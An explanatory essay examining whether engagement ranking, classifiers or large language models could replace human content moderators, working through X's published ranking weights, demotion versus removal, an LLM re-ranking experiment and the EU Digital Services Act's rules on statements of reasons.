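# Can content ranking replace human moderation, and what must it know about social norms?

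## How feeds are ranked, how posts are moderated, and what the replacement claim says

Content moderation on social media means deciding whether a post is acceptable under some rule or norm, and acting on the decision. A platform may remove the post, put a warning screen over it, suspend the author's account, or demote the post, which means leaving it online but showing it to fewer people. Platforms such as Facebook, X, TikTok and YouTube also use ranking systems, which are software that scores posts for each user and orders that user's feed by score.

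Software has ranked posts since the big platforms adopted ranked feeds in the 2010s. Moderation has relied much more on employees, contractors and volunteers, who read a post, compare it with the rules and decide what to do. Human moderation is expensive at the volume these platforms handle. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst cites early-2020s figures of 500 million tweets a day and more than 700,000 hours of new YouTube video, and suggests that saving a few billion dollars a year on moderation can turn a platform from a terrible idea into a potentially profitable one.

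The replacement claim is that software can take over moderation as it took over ranking, sorting acceptable posts from unacceptable ones without human judgement. Human judgement here means a person's decision on a case, with reasons that others can question. The claim sounds much more plausible for some kinds of software than for others.

### How a feed comes together

X is the easiest platform to describe, because it has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023, most fully in August 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is what X runs. Still, the main steps are clear, and Narayanan argues in the 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media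 Recommendation Algorithms* that the large platforms differ little in their basic logic.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. A platform holds too many posts to score each one for each user, so a fast, fairly crude search narrows them to a smaller pool, about 1,700 posts in the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined. Some come from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest by matching strangers' posts to the user's interests and past interactions.

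Filters then remove ineligible posts. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), the August 2026 code filters out duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. A separate filter uses safety labels such as spam, malicious link or hateful abuse. Under some of these labels, including spam, a post stays visible to the author's followers but is not recommended to anyone else.

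A model then scores the remaining posts by predicted engagement, which means recorded reactions such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will react in each of these ways. Narayanan explains that the model bases these estimates on how similar users have reacted to similar posts. The platform measures similarity mostly from behaviour, and it has plenty of data. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Predictions for a single person are still rough. By Narayanan's figures, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

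The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and the matching w is the weight the platform gives it. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts of what a user will do, while the weights are the platform's own judgement of how much a reply or a like is worth.

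In August 2026, X's weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and 20 for copying the post's link. Signs of displeasure had negative weights: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

Suppose the model predicts how a user, Dana, will react to two posts. Post A is a photograph of a bicycle that a friend has restored. Post B mocks a schoolteacher, by name, for crying at a public meeting. The table below gives hypothetical probabilities for five reactions and leaves out the rest.

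| Reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: weight × probability | Post B: probability | Post B: weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0004 | −0.094 |
| Score | | | 0.148 | | 0.346 |

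Post B scores more than twice as high as post A, although Dana is less likely to like it and forty times as likely to report it. Replies account for most of its score. Post B would rank below post A only if the probability of a report rose from 0.0004 to about 0.00125, or one in 800. For a user who often reports posts like this, the model might put that probability at 0.002, and post B would score slightly below zero.

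The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of past actions. Some coverage missed this distinction. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists replies and quotes at around 5 points per action. If the weights worked that way, one report would cancel 468 likes. Antipov writes that X's developers added a note the day after the release to correct this misreading. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a large weight it would have little effect on a post's score.

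In the last stage of ranking, X re-orders the posts. A feed in strict order of score could fill up with posts by one prolific author, so X lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If Dana did not follow the author of post B, its score would fall to 0.26, still ahead of the bicycle post. X also moves similar posts apart and lifts some little-seen posts by small accounts to around fifteenth place. The app then mixes in advertisements.

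Companies often change these weights. In 2018 Facebook weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5, according to Narayanan. X's reply weight was 13.5 in the 2023 code. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide, October 2026) reported that Musk, X's owner, had announced changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The August weights may therefore already be out of date.

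Real formulas usually include some terms unrelated to the user's reactions. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula that rewards likes, comments, shares and viewing time, then subtracts 6 times the probability that an account is fake, 7 times the probability that a post is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. Such probabilities come from classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely a post is to belong to a category, such as hate speech. Ranking systems use classifiers to move posts down the feed, and moderation systems use them to remove posts.

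### What happens to a reported post

Suppose Dana reports post B. On X, her report feeds back into ranking, where it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave as she does. It can also start a separate process to decide what happens to the post itself, and that decision usually applies to all users. A simple version of that process works as follows.

A harassment classifier gives Post B a score, say 0.81. The platform compares this with a threshold, the score above which a system acts on a post. Feerst gives the example of software that automatically blocks an image if it is more than 95% confident that the image shows a nipple. Engineers can combine conditions, so that the software must also be 80% confident that there is no baby in the picture, because the rule makes an exception for breastfeeding. They can also set two thresholds. The software might remove posts that score above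 0.95, leave alone posts below 0.60, and send everything in between, including Post B, to human moderators.

Post B joins a review queue, a list of posts awaiting a human decision. The queue needs an order too, and a platform might start with the posts that could do the most harm or are spreading fastest. Feerst notes that software can also sort posts by subject, so that likely extremist material reaches reviewers with expertise in it. The reviewer who opens post B has the company's policy and perhaps the surrounding thread. She has to decide whether the teacher is a private person, and whether the post criticises something he did in a public role or invites others to pile on. The word "harassment" doesn't settle these questions. She picks an outcome, and the platform applies it. If the author disagrees, he can appeal for a fresh decision.

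Noticing a post, judging it and acting on it are separate steps, and software may do one without the others. Companies do not always make clear which steps their statistics cover. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told Congress that AI took down more than 95% of the hate speech that the company removed, and that AI identified "98 or 99%" of the terrorist content it removed. Feerst takes the hate speech figure to cover all three steps but the terrorism figure to cover only noticing, after which a person probably made the decision.

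Neither percentage measures how good the decisions were. A company could truthfully report that software made 95% of its removals while most of the hate speech on its platform stayed up. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Precision is the share of posts the system acted on that broke the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. For example, a platform might test the same classifier at two thresholds on a day when users publish 10,000 posts, 200 of which break the harassment rule.

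| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts caught | Acceptable posts hit by mistake | Rule-breaking posts missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 90 of 100 = 90% | 90 of 200 = 45% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 160 of 240 = 67% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

The lower threshold catches 70 more rule-breaking posts, but it also catches 70 more acceptable ones. Whether it is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which can't be determined from the classifier. Accuracy is a poor guide, since a system that never acted on any post would be right about 9,800 out of 10,000, or 98%. Every count in the table also depends on someone having already decided which 200 posts broke the rule.

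An ordinary classifier learns its category from many posts that people have labelled. When the policy changes, people usually have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the model. With a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can follow written instructions, the company can instead supply a policy prompt, which is the moderation policy written as instructions. The model receives the prompt along with the post and returns a verdict and, on request, an explanation. An LLM can replace the classifier, the reviewer, or the person who hears the appeal, and the ranking system can also use its output. Bekavac and Mayer found X's own LLM, Grok, in the moderation, annotation and ranking parts of the 2025 code, though X did not publish the prompts.

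### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says algorithms can replace moderators may mean (a) that engagement ranking alone is enough, (b) that ranking plus classifiers is enough, or (c) that an LLM reading the policy can replace the human reviewer, while people still write the policy.

Version (a) is the strongest. People hide, mute and report what they object to, the model learns from their behaviour, and unacceptable posts sink without anyone ruling on them. It is hard to find a large company that says this outright, but Narayanan, drawing partly on internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook, attributes to the company's engineers the principle that "the algorithm knows best". By this reasoning, if users want more or less of some kind of content, that will show up in the data, and engineers need no opinion of their own. In the notes to its code from early 2026, X announced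 that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Its engineers had largely stopped choosing which facts about a post should count and had left that to a model built on Grok. But the announcement concerns ranking, and X keeps its safety filters. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said of the August release that outsiders could now see "the systems that filter out potentially problematic, rule-violating content".

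Under version (b), ranking orders the acceptable posts and classifiers keep out the rest. Zuckerberg's 2021 testimony is the natural company statement to cite for this version, although he reported a share of removals and did not say the remaining people were dispensable. The ambition was fairly common in the industry. Feerst describes highly accurate AI as "both the holy grail and the assumed inevitable end point of content moderation", and attributes this to cost.

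Meta has come closest to version (c), though in a qualified form. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which each new system takes over only after consistently beating the existing methods in tests. The company reports that its newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. People still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, including final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts. The stronger form of version (c) would hand those decisions to AI as well. This difference matters in practice because both Meta and TikTok have been cutting the number of people who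 review posts.

Versions (b) and (c) still rely on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they label the data used to train a classifier or write the policy given to an LLM. No person judges the individual case. Only version (a) tries to do without anyone's explicit view of what is acceptable, apart from whatever view is implicit in the choice of weights.

### The argument in five premises

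None of the companies has laid the claim out as a formal argument, but it needs something like the five premises below. The first four, if true, show that software can decide cases as well as people can. The fifth is needed to conclude that people are unnecessary. A premise may hold for some posts and fail for others, in which case the argument would justify replacing reviewers for, say, counterfeit-goods spam but not for harassment.

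1. Moderation is sorting on a scale. Each post has some degree of acceptability, and to moderate is to estimate that degree and draw a line. An engagement score and a classifier's probability are both single numbers, so on this view the dispute over post B comes down to whether 0.81 is the right number and where the line should go.

2. Software can learn acceptability from data that platforms hold. For version (a) the data are users' reactions, including their mutes and reports. For version (b) they are mainly past decisions by reviewers. Version (c) asks less of the platform's own records, because an LLM arrives with whatever it has absorbed from its training text and takes the rule from the policy prompt.

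3. The system has the context it needs. Whether post B is harassment may turn on who the teacher is, what happened at the meeting, and whether the author has been pursuing him for weeks. The premise says that facts of this kind are in the post, the thread or the account's history, or that the model can infer them well enough.

4. The system applies norms to new cases at least as well as people do. A social norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group should behave, upheld by approval and disapproval. New slang and new kinds of cruelty turn up that nobody had in mind when writing the policy, and someone or something has to extend the norm to them. The comparison is with actual reviewers, who make mistakes of their own, and so the premise does not require the software to be flawless.

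5. Nothing else of value goes when the people go. Imagine software whose verdicts matched those of good reviewers in every single case. A reviewer might still have been doing something besides producing verdicts, such as answering for a decision to the person it affects, or telling the policy team that a rule is a bad one. The premise says either that these contributions do not matter much or that a company can get them some other way.

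## Showing a post to fewer people instead of removing it

The first premise, that moderation is sorting on a scale, looks most convincing when a platform demotes a post. Removal is all or nothing, but with demotion a platform can hide a slightly unacceptable post from a little of its audience and a worse one from most of it. Ranking systems already score posts by degree, so moderation starts to look like one more term in the score.

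Platforms demote many posts. In July 2021, Facebook announced that it had removed over 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation since the start of the pandemic, and had labelled and demoted more than 167 million. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, cites these figures to argue that public debate about moderation has focused far too much on removal.

### How platforms demote

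*Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) gives the fullest account of the practice, drawing on company documents and background conversations with a dozen or more employees of five platforms. A platform can leave a post out of the pool of candidates for the feed, so that no user sees it there. It can keep the post in the pool but lower its score, so that the post appears less often but still reaches people whose interests it matches unusually well. It can also do either of these only for some users, such as those below a certain age or in a certain region.

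The system also needs a way to identify which posts to demote. According to Gillespie, Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for demotion as for removal, taking down posts with high scores and reducing the reach of posts that score a little lower. YouTube built a separate classifier and trained it on ratings from thousands of pieceworkers, who have time to search the web before deciding how false a video's claims are. They use the same training manual as the people who rate Google's search results.

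Demoting a post can shrink its audience so much that the effect is closer to removing it than to leaving it alone. YouTube reported in 2019 that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders can't really check this, because YouTube decides which videos count as borderline. *Amplification and Its Discontents*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the lawyer Daphne Keller, reports that in a Facebook experiment, demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false cut their views by 80% on average.

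In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg explained why Facebook demotes some posts instead of changing its rules to remove them. He argued that wherever the company draws the line, people engage more with posts the closer they come to it, so moving the line would only shift that engagement to posts near the new one. In conversation, employees gave Gillespie less noble reasons: demotion attracts fewer accusations of censorship than removal, and it lets a company act quickly against posts that its staff think are bad but can't yet describe in a rule.

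### The trouble with "borderline"

YouTube and Facebook call much of what they demote "borderline content". When YouTube announced its policy, it defined the term as content that comes close to violating its rules, and gave three examples of what it would stop recommending: phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks.

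It is hard to see which rule these videos come close to breaking. A flat-earth video is not a mild version of a threat or of pornography, and a more forceful argument would not make it one. Facebook demotes an even wider mix of content, including clickbait, contest giveaways, news of unclear origin and posts that nearly break any of its rules.

Gillespie objects that the word "borderline" implies that complicated social behaviour lies on a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable, cleanly divided by a rule. The company chose that boundary and can move it, but the word makes the boundary look natural and makes restricting posts near it look uncontroversial. He thinks demotion has more in common with a platform's other choices about what to feature, which he calls "sorting for" as opposed to "sorting out".

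Zuckerberg's argument that interest surges as posts approach the line also assumes that posts can be placed on a scale leading up to it. Gillespie calls this "a very specific theory of culture and taste" and doubts that it is correct. Facebook said its own research had found the surge, but the diagrams it published to explain it were sketches, not plots of data.

A defender of the premise could replace the single scale with separate ones for harassment, medical misinformation and clickbait, and keep most of the argument. Most large platforms run separate classifiers for separate rules. Separate scales answer part of the objection, but their scores still don't measure what the premise requires.

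Perhaps 30% of comments that read "you're dead when I see you" are threats and the rest are jokes between friends. If a classifier gives such a comment a score of 0.3, the comment is either a serious threat or no threat at all, and the score doesn't show which. By contrast, everyone may agree about exactly what a rude but permitted remark about somebody's haircut is, and that it is a bit unpleasant. A platform might reasonably want to demote both, the comment because it could be a threat and the remark because it is mildly unpleasant. But if the platform uses one classifier score for both removal and demotion, as Facebook seems to, it treats uncertainty about a post as though the post were mildly bad.

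### Value minus harm

A better score would keep the two apart. One simple version is

S = V − k × q × h

Here V is the value of showing the post, q is the probability that it breaks a rule, h is the severity of the harm if it does, and k is the weight the platform gives to harm compared with engagement. A platform would normally use the engagement score from its ranking system as V.

Post B, which mocked a schoolteacher for crying at a public meeting, had an engagement score of 0.346 and a harassment score of 0.81. Post A, the restored bicycle, had an engagement score of 0.148 and a negligible chance of breaking a rule. If the severity of harassment is 1, post B's score falls to 0.265 when k is 0.1, which still ranks it above post A, and to 0.103 when k is 0.3, which ranks it below. The two posts change places when k is about 0.24.

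Severity matters in the same way when there is more than one kind of harm. Suppose a third post has a 27% chance of giving dangerous medical advice. The post gets the same penalty as post B if the company rates such advice as three times as severe as harassment, and a third of that penalty if it rates the two as equally severe.

Engineers can check V by comparing how often users replied with what the model predicted. They can check q by giving careful reviewers a sample of posts with scores near 0.81 and seeing whether about 81 in 100 break the rule. They have no comparable way to show that 0.1 was the wrong value for k. The same is true of the penalties in the simplified formula described earlier, where somebody decided that clickbait deserved the largest one.

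A company can use data to learn a lot about the consequences of a weight, but it must still decide which consequences to care about, and how much. It might try several values of k on different groups of users and find that 0.3 keeps the most people on the platform a year later. That would settle the value of k only if the company had already decided to maximise the number of people who stay. The teacher may not have an account, in which case his distress would not enter the calculation. The company could also survey people about how bad a post is, but it must first choose whom to ask, and then decide how much amusement among a thousand readers would make up for one person's humiliation.

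Setting a removal threshold involves the same kind of choice, though less visibly. Suppose a platform removes a post only when it is at least 90% likely to break the rule. At exactly 90%, nine of every ten such posts break it. If the platform is indifferent between removing and keeping posts at that point, it is treating one wrongful removal as equal in harm to nine rule-breaking posts left up. That ratio may be sensible for rude comments but terrible for credible threats.

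This is a serious problem for version (a) of the replacement claim, in which users' reactions are supposed to make explicit judgement unnecessary. It is a much smaller problem for versions (b) and (c), whose supporters already accept that people choose the rules and can accept that people choose the weights too. A company could set k and h once and let software apply them to a billion posts.

### A million posts at 30%

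Suppose a platform's classifier gives each of a million posts a 30% chance of breaking a rule. If the classifier is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the actual frequencies, 300,000 of the posts break the rule and 700,000 do not. Each post would normally get 1,000 views, and the platform halves the reach of all of them.

The platform prevents 150 million views of rule-breaking posts, but it also takes 350 million views from posts that broke no rules. If it had instead removed posts only at a 90% threshold, it would have removed none of the million posts. Innocent authors would have lost no views, and the rule-breaking posts would have kept all 300 million of theirs.

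Removal also leads to mistakes, but on different posts. The table compares the million demoted posts with a million posts exactly at the 90% threshold, where removal is least accurate.

| | Halve the reach of a million posts at 30% | Remove a million posts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts affected | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Innocent posts affected | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Views lost by each innocent post | 500 | 1,000 |
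| Views lost by all innocent posts | 350 million | 100 million |
| Views of rule-breaking posts prevented | 150 million | 900 million |

A wrongly demoted post loses half as many views as a wrongly removed one, but demotion affects seven times as many innocent posts. In total, innocent authors lose three and a half times as many views, and the platform prevents far less harm. Innocent posts lose 2.3 views for every rule-breaking view that demotion prevents, compared with 0.11 for removal.

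Someone might still reasonably prefer demotion. A post that reaches 500 people still gives its author a hearing, which removal does not. Readers lose less than the table suggests, since they see other posts instead. A good ranking system would also do better than a flat 50% cut in views. When it subtracts a penalty from the post's score for each user, the post drops out first from the feeds of people who were only slightly interested in it, so the lost views are mostly ones they wouldn't have valued much.

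The flat cut is harder to justify using the score. Halving the reach of these posts loses value if an average view does more good than harm, and if it does more harm than good, the platform should not recommend them at all. Halving reach makes sense only under a further assumption, such as that harm grows faster than the audience, as it might when a rumour becomes believable because everyone has heard it.

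The errors may also be uneven, because classifiers tend to make the same mistake about the same kind of post. A nurse who writes about breast cancer could get a nudity score of 0.3 on everything she publishes and lose half her audience each time, even though a removal threshold of 0.9 would leave all her posts up. Sex workers and other marginalised groups have long complained of this treatment, and Gillespie thinks early evidence supports them. Losses can also compound, because the people who see a post today affect who sees it tomorrow. If a post spreads through three rounds of sharing and the system halves its reach at each round, its audience in the last round is an eighth of the normal size.

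But a post has no normal audience size to compare its reach with. Gillespie points out that reach depends on a post's quality, who happened to see it early, what else people had posted and what was in the news. An author who gets 500 views can't know whether she would have had 1,000 if the platform hadn't limited the post. If the platform had removed it, she could at least see that it was gone.

Keller, who was associate general counsel at Google until 2015, objects to proposed laws that would make platforms liable for amplifying illegal posts, because platforms may misjudge which posts are illegal. If platforms can identify illegal speech reliably, she argues, the law should make them delete it. If they can't, a law about amplification has the same problems as a law about deletion, because platforms will protect themselves by demoting lawful posts too. Her argument is strong when platforms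 demote posts because they are unsure whether to remove them. It is weaker when a company demotes clickbait, because the company may be quite sure that a post is clickbait and still not want to ban it.

The legal analysis *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) uses the term "reverse proportionality" to describe how platforms apply their least visible sanction to their most doubtful cases. People would have the most to argue about in these cases if they knew about the decision.

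### Harm from many acceptable posts

Despite the weaknesses described so far, ranking has an advantage over human moderators when harm comes from the accumulation of similar posts. A hypothetical fifteen-year-old, Mina, follows a few workout accounts. She lingers over videos about losing weight, the system predicts that she will watch more of them, and a month later 60 of the 100 posts in her daily feed are about fasting, calories or body measurements. All 60 are within the rules, and most would do no harm to most people.

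A moderator who received any one of those 60 posts would rightly leave it up, and removing them all would be unfair to the people who wrote them and to other readers. The problem is that Mina sees so many of them, which a moderator judging single posts can't tell. The ranking system has a record of everything it has shown her. It could limit posts about dieting to 10 in every 100 for her, or subtract a penalty that grows with the number she has already seen that week, without changing other people's feeds. It could treat posts about self-harm the same way, since one person's account of recovery may help a reader but the fortieth sad post of the evening may not.

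A platform that can see a pattern may still do nothing about it. The platform filled Mina's feed with diet videos using the same viewing history that could protect her. To protect her, someone has to decide that 60 posts on dieting are a problem when 60 posts on cycling are not, and choose the number at which to step in. The system also has to distinguish posts that encourage an eating disorder from posts by people recovering from one, which may use many of the same words. And a platform that tries to work out which users are vulnerable is collecting very sensitive information about them.

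The argument here is stronger than the evidence for it. Keller mentions that amplification may lead dieters to content promoting anorexia, and *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a teenager interested in fitness. Both are illustrations, and neither work measures how repeated exposure to permitted posts affects people. The examples do show that the relevant information is available to the ranking system but not to the reviewer.

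It also counts against the first premise as stated. Mina's sixtieth diet video has no fixed degree of acceptability, because whether she should see it depends on her and on the 59 before it. A ranking system can handle this because it scores each post afresh for each user, unlike a classifier that gives a post one score for everybody.

### Re-ranking with language models

Oak and colleagues tested whether an LLM could move harmful posts down a feed without special training. They gave the model two posts at a time and asked which was more harmful, or whether neither was. The post it picked gained a point. After the model had compared every pair in both orders, the researchers sorted the posts from fewest points to most.

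Their main test used text from YouTube videos that people had already labelled as harmful or harmless. The researchers drew random lists of 20 videos, 100 lists for each of five proportions of harmful content, from 10% to 50%. They compared the LLM with two existing classifiers, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation tool. Among other things, they measured how far down the list a user would get before meeting the first harmful video. The table shows this as a position out of 20, alongside the position a perfect ordering would achieve.

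| Ordering | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original random order | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Perspective | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, given examples of harm | 11.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Perfect order | 19 | 15 | 11 |

The LLM beat both classifiers at every proportion of harmful videos, but it was far from perfect. In lists where 30% of the videos were harmful, it moved the first harmful one from about third place to about fifth, even though there were enough harmless videos to fill the first fourteen places. A second measure gives most weight to the top of the list and runs from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best. On the same lists, it rose from 0.710 to 0.864 with the LLM and to 0.760 with OpenAI's classifier.

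Other models and data gave weaker results. Llama2-13B, an open model, did worse than OpenAI's classifier, and when the researchers gave it a definition of harm, its order was worse than random. On a set of comments labelled for toxicity, Perspective did much better than the LLM, though Oak and colleagues suspect that Google had trained it on those comments. On a set of posts labelled for hate speech, the LLM and both classifiers were nearly perfect.

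The models are now old, and a current one would probably do better, but it would not remove the limits of the design. The lists were random samples rather than real feeds, no users took part, and the model was given text but not the videos. Comparing every pair in a list of 20 takes 380 questions, which would be expensive to repeat every time a user visits. The model compared posts with one another and had no information about the reader, so the experiment also doesn't show whether an LLM could detect a pattern like Mina's.

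Defining harm is another problem. One version of the instructions listed video-game footage and clickbait titles with phrases such as "top 10" alongside self-injury and violent content. The researchers then asked the LLM which of two posts was more harmful, without telling it how a clickbait title compares with a dangerous stunt, so they let the LLM choose h in the formula. They could not tell from their measures whether it chose well, because these counted every harmful video as equally bad.

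More recent experiments have changed real users' feeds, but mostly with other aims. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one that let people re-order their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and another that re-ranked feeds to reduce anti-democratic values and partisan animosity. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers recruited 9,386 adults between July and October 2024 and compared five new ranking systems with the platforms' own. Four were designed to reduce political polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. One of the five used an LLM, GPT-4o, to find posts that challenged political stereotypes. Field experiments of this size show that researchers outside the platforms can test ranking systems on real users. A comparable test on self-harm or dieting would be harder to run ethically, because a comparison group of vulnerable users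 would have to keep seeing the posts.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms, defines "content moderation" as activities, automated or not, that aim to detect, identify and address content that is illegal or against a platform's terms (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022). The definition explicitly includes demotion and other measures that affect how visible or accessible such content is.

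When a platform demotes a post on these grounds, Article 17 requires it to give the author "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the law or rule at issue and the ways to challenge the decision. Deceptive commercial content posted in high volume (roughly, spam) is exempt. Leerssen concludes that the Act in effect prohibits secret demotion, with few exceptions.

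A law like this needs a way to distinguish a demoted post from one that simply ranks low. Leerssen proposes to define demotion as an adjustment that a platform makes to an engagement-based relevance score after calculating it. In the formula above, V would be ordinary ranking, and subtracting k × q × h would be demotion. This definition is workable, but X's penalty for a predicted report is part of V, so a post that ranks low because the model predicts users will report it would probably not count as demoted, and its author would get no explanation. A platform that relied entirely on engagement ranking, as in version (a), might have to give its users hardly any explanations.

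The Amsterdam District Court applied Article 17 to a visibility restriction in July 2024. Danny Mekić, a legal academic with over 20,000 followers on X, had criticised a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him they had trouble finding his account. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) recounts that X answered his emails after a month with a general statement of policy. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that his posts about the law had triggered a restriction, which the company had reversed after an internal review. X's system had apparently misclassified his criticism of the law as content connected with child sexual abuse.

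X argued that removing an account from search suggestions was not a form of moderation that required reasons. The court disagreed and found that X had breached Article 17 and the duty to provide a point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Mekić received the $1.87 he had asked for, a share of his subscription fee. His case was relatively easy to prove because anyone can type a name into the search box and see whether it comes up. Leerssen notes that an author whose posts only appear lower in other people's feeds would find this much harder to prove.

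Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. More of these statements concern shopping than social media. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that groups the data by platform, attributes hundreds of millions of statements a month to Google Shopping, which files one for each product it delists.

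The database is little help in finding out how often platforms demote posts. Its summary page lists disabling access, removal and "other restriction" as the three most common restrictions, and gives no separate count for demotion. The records have also been unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites research finding that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but none in the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that social media platforms often leave out optional but informative details.

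Users can contest a demotion through the platform's complaints system. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms have overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions of all kinds that users contested this way. Because platforms reverse so many contested decisions, it is important to know how sure they were when they acted. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined the standard format for entries in the database and found no field for why a matter was unsettled. A platform that demotes a post because it has a 30% chance of breaking a rule can therefore record the rule and the demotion, but not how uncertain it was.

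## Whether clicks, votes and ratings reveal what is acceptable

The second premise is that software can learn what is acceptable from data that platforms hold. Platforms have plenty of data about how people react to posts, but a reaction isn't a judgement about acceptability. Someone who replies to a post may be agreeing with it, correcting it or threatening its author. A platform must make assumptions about who is reacting and why to infer what is acceptable from those reactions.

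How much a ranking system must assume about social norms depends on the signal it uses. Engagement data is plentiful, but users who like a post aren't answering a question about whether it is acceptable. A platform can also ask people to rate posts and look for agreement between groups that usually disagree, or ask users which values they hold and rank posts to match.

### What X's model learns from reactions

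X is a good test of engagement as a signal because its engineers say they have removed almost all of their own rules about what is relevant to a user. In the notes published with its May code, X (2026) lists 15 reactions that the model predicts for every post. Eleven are signs of interest, such as enlarging a photograph or just lingering, and the other four are signs of displeasure, which carry negative weights. By August the model was making about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide whose author used AI to read the code.

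The model only forecasts reactions, so whether a post is false or cruel matters only if it changes what people tap. Under version (a) of the replacement claim, that engagement ranking is enough by itself, moderation therefore depends entirely on the four negative reactions.

User reactions have some value as a signal. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an essay on the company's 2023 code, welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the system what they don't want. X has also made the signal harder to abuse. Antipov reports that a negative reaction counts in ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have much less effect. Some posts also annoy nearly everyone, such as a fake message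 about an undelivered parcel. People of every political view will mute and report it, and a system that learned only from those reactions would probably be fairly good at ranking it low.

Post B, the one mocking a schoolteacher, is harder. Suppose that 10% of users are likely to object to it and would each report it with a probability of 0.002, while the other 90% find it funny and would each report it with a probability of 0.00005. If X showed the post to 100,000 users at random, about 25 would report it. But X ranks posts for each user. With the other probabilities as before, post B scores about −0.03 for the 10% and 0.43 for the 90%, so the ranking system shows it almost entirely to the 90%. Then 100,000 views produce about 5 reports.

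A cruel post is no less cruel when a ranking system shows it to people who don't mind it. A small number of reports might mean that a post is harmless, or that the system has steered it away from anyone who would complain. Personalisation makes these two cases hard to tell apart, and harder still as its predictions improve.

Version (a) works only if the people who see a post are the ones whose objections matter, and if they object by pressing a button. The teacher may not use X, and members of a group devoted to mocking teachers will not report one another. People may also press a button without objecting to anything. A football fan who taps "not interested" on a ballet video, for example, is not judging whether ballet is acceptable. X's August weights penalise a predicted "not interested" tap more heavily than a predicted block, which is sensible for a system designed to avoid boring people.

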